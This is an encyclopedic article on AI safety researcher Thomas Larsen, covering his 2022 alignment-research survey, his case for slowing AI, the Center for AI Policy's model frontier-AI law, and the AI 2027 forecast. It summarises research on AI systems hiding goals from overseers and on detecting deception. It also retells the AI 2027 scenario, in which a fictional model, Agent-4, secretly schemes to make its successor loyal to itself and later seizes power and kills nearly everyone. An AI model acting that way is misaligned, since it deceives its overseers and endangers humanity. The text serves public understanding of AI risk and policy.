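# Thomas Larsen on short AI timelines, AI 2027 and frontier AI legislation

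## Larsen's 2022 survey of alignment research and his turn to policy

Thomas Larsen is an AI safety researcher, best known as a co-author of "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and as lead author of "AI 2040: Plan A", a 2026 proposal to delay the most powerful systems. He worked in technical research and lobbying before turning to forecasting. He studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Michigan and did machine learning research in computer vision there, according to Soroush Pour's notes to *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen* (2023), a podcast episode. In the summer of 2022 he joined SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and worked under the theorist John Wentworth. He returned in the winter 2023 cohort under Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does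 mathematical work on the foundations of AI safety. He also did research at MIRI. Larsen says in MATS's profile of him that without the programme he would have been teaching himself an abstruse branch of theory because he liked mathematics.

In 2023 he co-founded the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that drafted a law for advanced AI. He is now Research Lead at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals.

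### The problem and its vocabulary

Developers train a modern AI system with an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. Alignment means getting the system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, which a good score does not guarantee. In one experiment from David Krueger's group at Cambridge, researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. The agent had learned a different goal even though the measure was fine, which researchers call inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the measure itself is wrong. A more capable system might also hide such a goal and behave well only while people are checking.

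Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be about as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and a superintelligence would be much better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Superintelligence may come soon after AGI, because once AI does the research that produces better AI, each generation can speed up the next. The rapid progress that follows is called an intelligence explosion. "Takeoff" is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, and "timelines" are forecasts of when these developments will happen.

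In 2022, Larsen's median forecast was that AGI was about ten years away. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, at roughly 70%. Eli Lifland, his co-author that summer, had a median of 25 to 30 years and put the chance of catastrophe at about 45%.

### What everyone was doing, and why

Larsen and Lifland published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* in August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work. The survey took about 75 hours, and Larsen wrote about 85% of it. The first-person opinions are his unless attributed to Lifland. None of the groups had endorsed the descriptions of their work. Larsen and Lifland expected mistakes and cited Cunningham's Law, the adage that the best way to get the right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one.

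An entry typically describes the problem a group was working on and its method, includes a guess at the motivation where that was unclear, and ends with a frank opinion. A table at the top lists head counts and founding dates for 24 groups and individuals. An appendix sorts them by how hard they thought alignment was, whether they hoped to solve it directly or build AI that would solve it for them, and how conceptual or experimental their work was. It places MIRI, Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center at the conceptual end, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture among those mostly running experiments.

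The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then three researchers around Paul Christiano, was working on "eliciting latent knowledge". Given an AI that predicts the state of the world and acts on its predictions, ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to reveal the first model's beliefs to people. The obvious method, rewarding the reporter for answers that human labellers mark as correct, can fail when the humans are fooled, because the reporter can earn the reward by predicting what a human would think. Larsen doubted that a solution existed even in theory. He also worried that training an AI against its reporter would push it towards whatever the reporter misses. Still, he called the agenda one of the most promising, because success would let people detect deception.

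Larsen was less enthusiastic about ARC's other project, in which Beth Barnes was building tests of whether a language model could successfully seek power. He thought there was about a 70% chance that AGI capabilities would jump too fast for such tests to help.

Larsen criticized three areas of research at Anthropic, which had about 35 technical staff. The company had fine-tuned a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Larsen thought this left the core of the problem untouched, because a better-behaved chatbot in 2022 told him little about aligning AGI. Chris Olah's team worked on interpretability, trying to understand a network's internal computations by tracing small circuits of neurons. Larsen expected this to fail at scale because he thought networks were hard to interpret mainly because of their size, though he said an example of larger networks becoming easier to interpret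 would change his mind. He also asked why Anthropic could not share its research on how performance grows with data and computing power privately with safety researchers. He wanted the interpretability team to publish less too, because he thought buying time mattered more than knowing more about safety, a view that underlies most of his later argument.

Conjecture, a London company of about 20 people, planned as if AGI were five to ten years away. It hoped to use language models to speed up alignment research while keeping them from becoming agents with their own goals. It reasoned that a model that only predicts text does not pursue anything in the world. Larsen was "very excited" about this approach but dismissed OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, an apparent inconsistency that a footnote addresses. OpenAI's plan relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes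 and so, he thought, tends to give it goals. The distinction is reasonable, but leading companies now train their models heavily with reinforcement learning and sell them as agents, so the models that need to be made safe are not the kind he preferred.

Throughout these opinions, Larsen asked whether a method would still work on a system far more capable than its overseers, with no second attempt. This test suits a fast takeoff. Larsen granted that several projects he rated poorly would look better if takeoff were slow and failures showed up early, so a reader who expects gradual progress can accept his descriptions but reject much of his ranking.

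### Corrections and successors

The DeepMind entry drew the most useful corrections, and Larsen rewrote it in response. He had admitted in the original post that he did not know much about what DeepMind's alignment researchers were doing. Rohin Shah, one of those researchers, replied with a list of about ten lines of work, including latent knowledge, interpretability, deception and reward tampering, and added that the team had no unified agenda to summarise. Some of the work was unpublished. A colleague put the two alignment teams at 20 to 25 full-time staff and corrected the appendix's placement of them on alignment difficulty.

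Krueger complained that academic groups, including his own, were missing, and Larsen and Lifland added several. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind's twenty-odd people had received a slightly less detailed write-up than Team Shard, a handful of researchers who had been working together for a few months. As these errors show, the survey was good on people who explained their work on LessWrong but thin on those who published in journals or worked privately inside companies. Because it reflects one community's discussions, a group's absence from it is weak evidence about that group's work.

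Newcomers used Larsen's survey heavily, but it soon became outdated. In November 2023, Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* warned that existing overviews were mostly too old to guide anyone. By then, Redwood Research had dropped its project of training a model never to describe injuries and was studying how to use an untrusted AI safely. Tamera Lanham had taken her summer project, on making models reason in readable English, to Anthropic. Work on the power-seeking tests that Larsen had doubted had grown to involve 13 people at ARC and perhaps 50 elsewhere, by Leech's estimate. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. The shallow review became a series, which took over from Larsen's survey as a guide to the field.

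### The case for buying time

The survey already contains Larsen's reasons for leaving technical work. He closed it by arguing that many organisations have economic and social motives to build AGI before anyone has solved alignment, and that a safe outcome requires all of them to refrain. If people could get them to refrain without AI's help, he thought the field should stop alignment research and work on that instead, since alignment research usually speeds up AI a little. If getting them to refrain required an aligned AGI, researchers would need more time to build one, so he thought slowing AI development would help in either case.

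On 5 November 2022 Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez turned this into a recommendation in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that existing alignment methods would probably fail. They guessed that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to delay AGI or to make the companies more cautious, and they wanted roughly half to do so.

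Their first premise is that delaying AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work. A commenter called Emrik considered a case where *N* people of equal ability do alignment research and AGI is *t* years away. One more researcher would add *t* years of work, while someone who delayed AGI by *d* years would add *N* × *d*, so buying time adds more whenever *N* × *d* is greater than *t*. With 300 researchers and ten years to go, a delay of just over 12 days is enough.

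Delaying AGI by 12 days is harder than it sounds. Another reader estimated that roughly 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI. If one person working for a time *t* cancels out the work of one average developer, AGI is delayed by *t*/30,000. That gives the 300 researchers *t*/100 of extra working time in total, a hundredth of what the same person would have added by doing research. So the premise holds only for people who can offset the work of about 100 average developers. Larsen and his co-authors did have such cases in mind, hoping that a convincing test result might lead several companies to slow down at once, possibly for years. But their estimate that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research came from a calculation they had not published.

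The second premise is that research time is worth more just before AGI than earlier. A pause at that point would come when the field is largest and researchers know which kind of system they have to align. They could also use near-AGI systems as assistants, which, according to a guess in the post, might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022.

The next premise is comparative advantage. The three believed that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, but that a median researcher could still write a clear paper on goal misgeneralisation or organise a useful meeting between laboratories. They concluded that median researchers should buy time for the best ones. This is perhaps the weakest step, since the post also concedes that it is extremely hard to tell which of the best junior researchers will become exceptional.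 The last premise is that buying time has side benefits, since companies that take the danger seriously might coordinate better and accept the extra cost of a safer system.

Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could hand the lead to someone less careful. The post argued that these companies were probably more than six months ahead and that audits and publication limits could spread to newcomers. It also argued that most of the danger came from having no solution at all, so it was worth accepting a somewhat higher risk that a careless developer would take the lead. This argument depends on the leading companies being few and receptive. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks after the post, and the number of well-funded competitors soon grew.

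Other critics thought the advice would backfire if many people took it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, counted buying time among the best uses of his own time but expected a mass movement to make things worse, because advocacy tempts people to exaggerate and telling the world how powerful AGI will be attracts more people to build it. Shah made a similar case under the follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*. He had asked at least 19 people to argue for working on AI risk, and only two gave him a case he did not find clearly flawed. He therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread bad arguments, and he thought the more useful items on the list were best done by joining the companies' own safety teams. One reply was that people could learn to argue better in a few months. Lawrence Chan, another researcher, defended some of the proposals but agreed that they would not scale.

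Larsen and Shah disagree more fundamentally about whether technical work can keep pace. Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that researchers can already make step-by-step progress on overseeing superhuman systems and will probably see problems coming. If he is right, time is less scarce than Larsen supposed. Larsen has not given up on technical research either. His later grant notes include $40,000 for a theoretical alignment project, which he supported because few people were seriously trying to solve the problem, though he expected the project to come to nothing.

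The 2022 posts were mostly about persuading companies, and their authors admitted they had little experience with government. One commenter called this the gap and argued that safety researchers underestimated what the US government could do. In a discussion with Larsen, Wentworth told him to stop thinking about raising concern in general and ask which people had to make which decision. For regulation, he said, that meant finding the people who would write the law, those who would decide whether it passed, and those who would enforce it.

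In forum comments from 2023, Larsen asked researchers who hoped to build an AI that would make the world safe why they weren't working directly on making it safe. He listed writing policy among the useful alternatives to alignment research. That August he announced the Center for AI Policy and said governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. He thought they would need secured computing resources, an understanding of the risks, and a readiness to shut projects down.

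## The Center for AI Policy's model law for frontier AI

The Center for AI Policy set out to write model legislation, a complete draft law that members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. Larsen was its first executive director. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, was legislative director, and Olivia Jimenez, who had joined Larsen the year before in arguing for buying time, was chief of staff. According to the center's August 2023 launch post, most groups in the field were doing research and building credibility to use later. Larsen's group wanted to pass a law while politicians were paying attention.

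The plan combined three legal tools. A federal authority would monitor the hardware that companies use to train AI, so the government would know who was able to build a frontier system. Companies would also need a license from that authority to develop one. Finally, developers would face strict liability for severe harms, so an injured person would have to show that the AI caused the harm but not that the developer had been careless. American courts already treat blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a later model bill for US states, extends the idea to frontier AI on the ground that a large failure could do more damage than any victim could absorb or insure against. Licensing is meant to prevent such harm, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

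When a reader asked about the risks of going ahead alone, Larsen said the project might do damage through political blunders or by polarising the issue. Some senior people he had consulted were pessimistic about the project.

### Larsen's position on a pause

In September 2023 Larsen contributed a policy proposal, in a personal capacity, to an Effective Altruism Forum debate on whether to pause AI development. He wrote that he was not advocating a pause at that time. He thought a pause would help only if governments used it to set up rules that would keep reducing the risk after it ended. He said those rules should give the government visibility into AI development and a way to stop dangerous systems. In the comments he said he favoured building the world's capacity for a long pause, and that he was not excited about any version that ended with a return to normal progress.

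Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, describes a similar plan from another participant, David Manheim, for an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. It would readily approve small systems and test frontier models for abilities such as hacking or copying themselves to other computers. Supporters answered libertarian doubts by saying that when regulation fails, it predictably prevents too much. That is reassuring to someone who, like Larsen in 2022, thinks a catastrophe more likely than not, but it is a reason to oppose the law for someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, as some of his readers did.

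### The first thresholds

The centre's 2023 licensing proposal counted a model as frontier AI if it met any one of several thresholds, including training on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) or scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Larsen had set the MMLU threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best model that anyone could download. He saw little point in regulating weaker models, since people could use Llama 2 instead, but thought it plausible that someone could develop a stronger model into something dangerous.

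The centre had also said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, replied that nearly every language model of the previous six months, including Llama 2, had been trained on at least a trillion tokens. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results. Larsen dropped the token limit, promised to exempt existing open models and reworded the claim. He said the definition set out which models the agency would have authority over, and that the agency would restrict far fewer. Clearly safe models would get a fast track, and he planned lower tiers with only reporting requirements. Another commenter doubted that this would work, because an agency facing thousands of harmless applications would either approve everything or become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish.

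A harder problem is that any fixed limit becomes outdated as algorithms improve. One reader supposed that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 arithmetic operations of training with 2023 methods. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every year, then after ten years the same model takes 10^27/2^10 operations, or roughly 10^24. A limit that still works in ten years must therefore start a thousand times lower or fall every year, and either way it eventually covers many ordinary developers. Someone else proposed defining frontier AI as a percentage of the best current performance. This would exclude ordinary developers, but a model that was dangerous when it was new would no longer be covered once better ones came out.

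### Who wrote the 2024 act

Larsen gave up the executive directorship within months. Pour's podcast notes from 2023 already list him as director of strategy, and by April 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten was describing him as the centre's former executive director. The centre put its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act online by 11 March 2024 and announced it on 9 April in its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with Green-Lowe speaking as executive director. Larsen is therefore responsible for the 2023 plan and its thresholds, and the organisation for the text of the act. The bill had no congressional sponsor when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted the same day in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

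### One training run under the act

*RTFB* (2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the act clause by clause. By his account, a company that wanted to train a general-purpose model about as capable as the best on the market would have to deal with a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation.

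The company first works out which of four tiers its model belongs to. A model whose final training run uses fewer than 10^24 operations, about three times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-3, starts in the lowest tier, which requires no filing. Above that, a developer registers a training plan covering the maximum compute, the location and the system's purpose, then tests the model every month. If the model reaches 80% on any of the act's benchmarks, it becomes "high-concern", and the developer has to stop training and report it. This company's model is high-concern from the start because that tier includes any system at or very near the frontier.

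The company therefore needs separate permits for its hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights and for deployment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone with a copy can run the model. The hardware permit covers one set of machines. To get it, the company must show how it will check its customers' identities, keep hackers out and prevent physical theft. It must apply again if it substantially expands the set. The government would also keep a registry of high-performance AI chips.

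A company applying to train a model has to provide more. It states the most advanced capabilities it intends to produce, why they would be safe, and a theory that predicts how they will develop during the run. It also commits to a compute budget and a schedule, and explains how it would stop the model from escaping and what it would do if the predictions failed, up to halting the run and telling the government. In 2023, Larsen had defended his broad definition of frontier AI by arguing that it is hard to predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. If he was right, few honest applicants could score well on this part.

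The agency picks three officials at random to decide each application, from a pool of what the act calls AI judges. They have 60 days and can draw on private technical evaluators. They score the application on these plans, on its plans for insurance and reporting accidents, and on the applicant's reputation. Then they approve it, reject it, attach conditions or ask for changes. A company that loses can go to an appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to court. Mowshowitz thought this gave companies too many chances when the worst error would be approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill, noted as a counterweight that it gives a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough.

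Once training ends, the company needs permission to keep the weights and then to release the model to a specified group of users. To release the model, it must provide evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" and plans for monitoring it and shutting it down. The panel also considers whether the model could help someone build a bioweapon, spread on its own or speed up AI research. The company must apply again if the model or its group of users changes substantially.

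The agency could still place the model in the top tier, "extremely high-concern", which it would have a year to define under the act. The criteria for releasing such a model include mathematical proof of alignment and an inherent inability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz concluded that no such system could pass with current methods, and he approved of that. In effect, the act contains a ban, and Congress would let the agency decide which models it covers.

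If the company releases its model and it causes harm, victims can sue under strict liability, with an exception for genuine error. The company cannot plead that it did not foresee the misalignment or that the model was open source. Training after a rejection, or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, is a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever having applied is only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz disliked that this gives a company that expects to be rejected an incentive not to apply.

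### Too much power

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the act in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, concentrating on its emergency powers. The president could declare an AI emergency and then suspend permits, seize weights and impose a general moratorium for up to a year, and would need Congress to continue after that. The head of the agency could also shut down the whole frontier industry without the president, for six months by Chilson's account. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that such an order would lapse after two months unless the president approved it. Both may be right, if six months is the maximum and two is the limit without approval. Two months is still a long time for one official to close an industry. Mowshowitz asked what critics would want a president to do about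 an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and doubted that waiting for Congress was an answer. The possibility of such a threat is a good reason to have an emergency power, though a narrower one would be enough.

The rule-making clauses are harder to defend. Congress can veto a federal agency's rule, and the agency may not then reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the act, a rule would count as different if it changed a single important threshold or penalty by 20%, so if Congress rejected a limit of 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue the rule with a limit of 1.2 × 10^25. If a rule made the definitions or scoring stricter, courts could weaken it only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Even Mowshowitz, who called the act serious and thoughtful, wanted the 20% clause removed.

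Chilson also said the act would govern AI systems as harmless as weather forecasting, while Green-Lowe said it explicitly exempted such systems. By Mowshowitz's account, weather models, self-driving cars and search engines are on a list of systems that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, so the act would place a light burden on them rather than exempt them.

At the high-concern level, the act comes close to prohibiting open models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developers cannot trace users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent harmful modifications or switch it off, and users can remove its alignment with further training. The act requires the judges to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions, but by Mowshowitz's count, an open model would score zero on five of its eight criteria for deployment. Green-Lowe answered that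 open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither concession helps a project that cannot meet the criteria. Mowshowitz defends the act more candidly, accepting that it would outlaw the most capable open models and arguing that any serious law against the danger would have to do so.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permits an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's approval before speaking. Supporters compare AI with drugs and weapons, which the federal government already licenses. Whether the permits are constitutional depends partly on whether courts would treat training a model as speech or as making a product.

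### The 2025 version

In April 2025, Green-Lowe's team issued a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (Center for AI Policy, 2025). It kept a dedicated federal office, permits, hardware security, liability and emergency powers, and added compensation for innocent parties. It reduced the scope considerably by exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited uses. Independent auditors would examine a frontier model and certify its safeguards, and the federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit. A company would make its technical arguments to a specialist auditor instead of a random panel, though this raises the question of who pays the auditor and what happens to an auditor who refuses to certify a model.

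A reader of the new draft found it too prescriptive for a technology that changes so quickly. Parts of its definition used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the reader expected to cover many harmless models at first and later miss dangerous ones that needed less compute. The centre pointed to the clause that lets the agency update every technical threshold by regulation, and to a deputy administrator whose main task would be to keep the standards current. This reply addresses the thresholds but not the reader's other worry, that permits themselves might turn out to be the wrong method. It also strengthens Chilson's complaint, because an agency that can rewrite the definitions decides how far the law reaches.

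Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested regulating large AI developers as companies instead of trying to identify dangerous models. The $1 billion floor is a step towards this, but a small company that finds a much cheaper way to train a frontier model would fall outside the law.

In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy described the bill as roughly the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival", but also offered to split it up, help with compromises and go without credit. It had three smaller proposals for offices that found even this too much. Congress had not passed the bills the centre had helped to edit during the previous two years. In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations and warned that the centre would otherwise have to close.

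### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Eighteen months later, three bills in Congress included many of the provisions that had made the 2024 act look extreme. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

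| Proposal | Regulator | Condition for release | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model act | New separate agency | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Panels of three officials, with private evaluators |
| 2025 model act | New federal office | Deployment permit | Independent auditors, then the office |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Within the Commerce Department | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Independent verification organisations |
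| MONITOR Act | Within the Commerce Department | Government approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Within the Commerce Department | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the longer draft from which they took it, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. Under the July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would assess a "very large frontier developer" on its safety framework, governance and monitoring of risks. This is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach than to that of the 2024 act, which called for examining each model and each set of machines.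 Obernolte does not formally support Trahan's revised version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the centre's original idea of a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The 2024 act would have required approval at four points, and the important difference is that one of them came before the training run. That matters if a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

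The SAFE AI Act addresses that danger by having government staff test models both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and then a discussion draft. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The liability section of the 2024 act covers much of the same ground, and its drafters also ruled out unforeseen misalignment as a defence.

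Unlike the 2024 act, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing them. The center could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim thinks these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under the 2024 act, the government could refuse a particular training run or, in an emergency, stop all of them, but it had no ordinary power to set the pace of development. The 2024 act went further on hardware, with a registry of chips that is not among the features Hashim and colleagues describe in any of the three bills.

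Licensing, outside audits and liability are standard ways to regulate a dangerous industry, and many groups were proposing them for AI, so these resemblances do not show that anyone in Congress worked from the centre's text. One difference happens to match advice the centre received in 2024. A political professional whom Mowshowitz consulted called the act well drafted but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing department could do the work.

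None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim considers its biggest problem given the speed of AI progress. The 2024 act had a similar weakness, because it gave the agency up to 30 months to write release requirements for the most dangerous systems. The SAFE AI Act would at least let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a project almost immediately.

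## AI 2027 and the case for short timelines

In April 2025, while his former colleagues were finishing their second bill, Larsen and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a story with specific dates in which AI goes from unreliable assistants to superintelligence in under three years. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of the scenario and its two endings, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had done scenario planning at OpenAI, and his 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like" had held up well. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style. Larsen was not responsible for the statistics behind the scenario's dates. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the supplement on timelines, and FutureSearch, a forecasting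 company, supplied independent estimates for timelines and takeoff.

AI 2027 also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people play companies and governments for four hours. The exercises start in April 2027 of the story, because its authors thought their predictions were nowhere near robust after that point. Most exercises ended with superintelligence, and a few with a world war.

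### The chain of events

The first half of the scenario, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat its rivals. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 is automating much of the company's coding, and OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI.

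AI 2027 calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, which means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress, while the rest comes from more compute. Diminishing returns still apply. With a multiplier of 100, researchers would make ten years of ordinary progress in 36.5 days, then face the same obstacles they would otherwise have faced after ten years.

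In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government, with about 12% of the world's AI compute, starts merging its companies' research into one national effort in mid-2026. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best people at building experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste"). Chinese spies steal its weights in February, and from then on neither China nor the US feels able to slow down.

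By September, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 are making a year of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's staff can no longer follow the work in detail, and they have asked Agent-4 to align its successor. They then find evidence that it is planning to make the successor loyal to itself instead. Someone leaks the finding to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

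In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 builds a superintelligence that serves its own goals, wins the trust of officials, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can run the economy. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from older models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain builds an aligned superintelligence a few months later, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

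*Thoughts on AI 2027* objected to the scenario's single front-runner, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and researchers carry ideas between them. One of the scenario's authors conceded that the race had become tighter than he had realised. The size of the lead matters to the plot because a company three months ahead has time to stop and check its model, but two weeks probably isn't long enough.

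### Why 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in 2024, but had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

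AI 2027 warns that events in 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster than it describes, although its title was bound to be read as a prediction for that year. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 extend existing trends in compute and test scores, while those for 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, for which there was almost no data.

### Larsen's own forecast

In early 2026, Larsen wrote in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong, that he saw roughly a 12% chance of AI research being fully automated by the scenario's date, about the same as when the scenario came out. His median was "something like early 2030s". In 2022 he expected AGI in about ten years, which also put his median in the early 2030s. The milestones differ slightly, but his date seems to have moved very little over four years of rapid progress.

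Larsen expects a faster takeoff than the one in AI 2027, which he co-wrote. He thinks that within a few months of surpassing the best people at everything, AI will be "wildly superhuman", with self-replicating nanotechnology and enough political skill to take control without spending years keeping up a pretence of human government. A co-author replied that his own median estimate for this step was two to four times longer.

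Larsen also doubts the happier ending, in which AI development slows down. He put the chance of a slowdown lasting a few months at maybe 40%, and the chance that such a slowdown would be enough to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI at maybe 30%. Together, these imply about a 12% chance of the ending's basic course. The same co-author thought the second figure should be closer to 65%, but he included cases where alignment needs little extra time. Kokotajlo added that Agent-4 lets itself be shut down too easily.

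Larsen puts the overall chance of an AI takeover at around 70%, the same figure he gave for existential catastrophe in 2022. He used the takeover estimate to work out how much risk would disappear if the world became immune to biological weapons. He gave a 1/4 chance that misaligned AI would attempt a takeover before it surpassed top human experts, and a 1/3 chance that such an attempt would rely on a bioweapon. Multiplying these by 70% gives about 6%, which he raised to 8% to allow for later systems. A commenter pointed out that an AI deprived of bioweapons would try its next best plan, so the true reduction should be smaller. Larsen had only partly allowed for this, and he called all the numbers rough.

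Larsen fears the kind of misalignment Agent-4 has. He compares it to an insider threat, an employee secretly working against the company rather than one who cuts corners. He said the models of early 2026 were misaligned only in the milder sense, in that they were not consistently honest with him and often did not try as hard as they could. In *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI*, an episode of the podcast The Intelligence Horizon, he called superintelligence highly likely within our lifetimes and plausible within a few years, and was pessimistic that people would deal with the risks in time.

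### The 2025 timelines model

The most detailed attack on the dates came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. One of the two methods in the timelines supplement extrapolated time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

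4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, and on the same day whether it starts at a fraction of a second or an hour. Titotal argued that the authors had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted the historical data poorly, and that a graph they had circulated did not show the curve their model used.

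Lifland accepted several of the errors and corrected the model, but he defended accelerating growth. He thought that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so the later doublings should be easier. That is a reason to expect some acceleration, but not to favour 10% over 3%. He also pointed out that the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. By August 2026 his group was describing "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation or how sharply the trend will bend. On the model, titotal was largely right, but Larsen's early-2030s median was already later than the date titotal was criticising.

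### Forecasting from coding speed

The August 2026 forecast relies mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Larsen did not contribute an estimate. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code.

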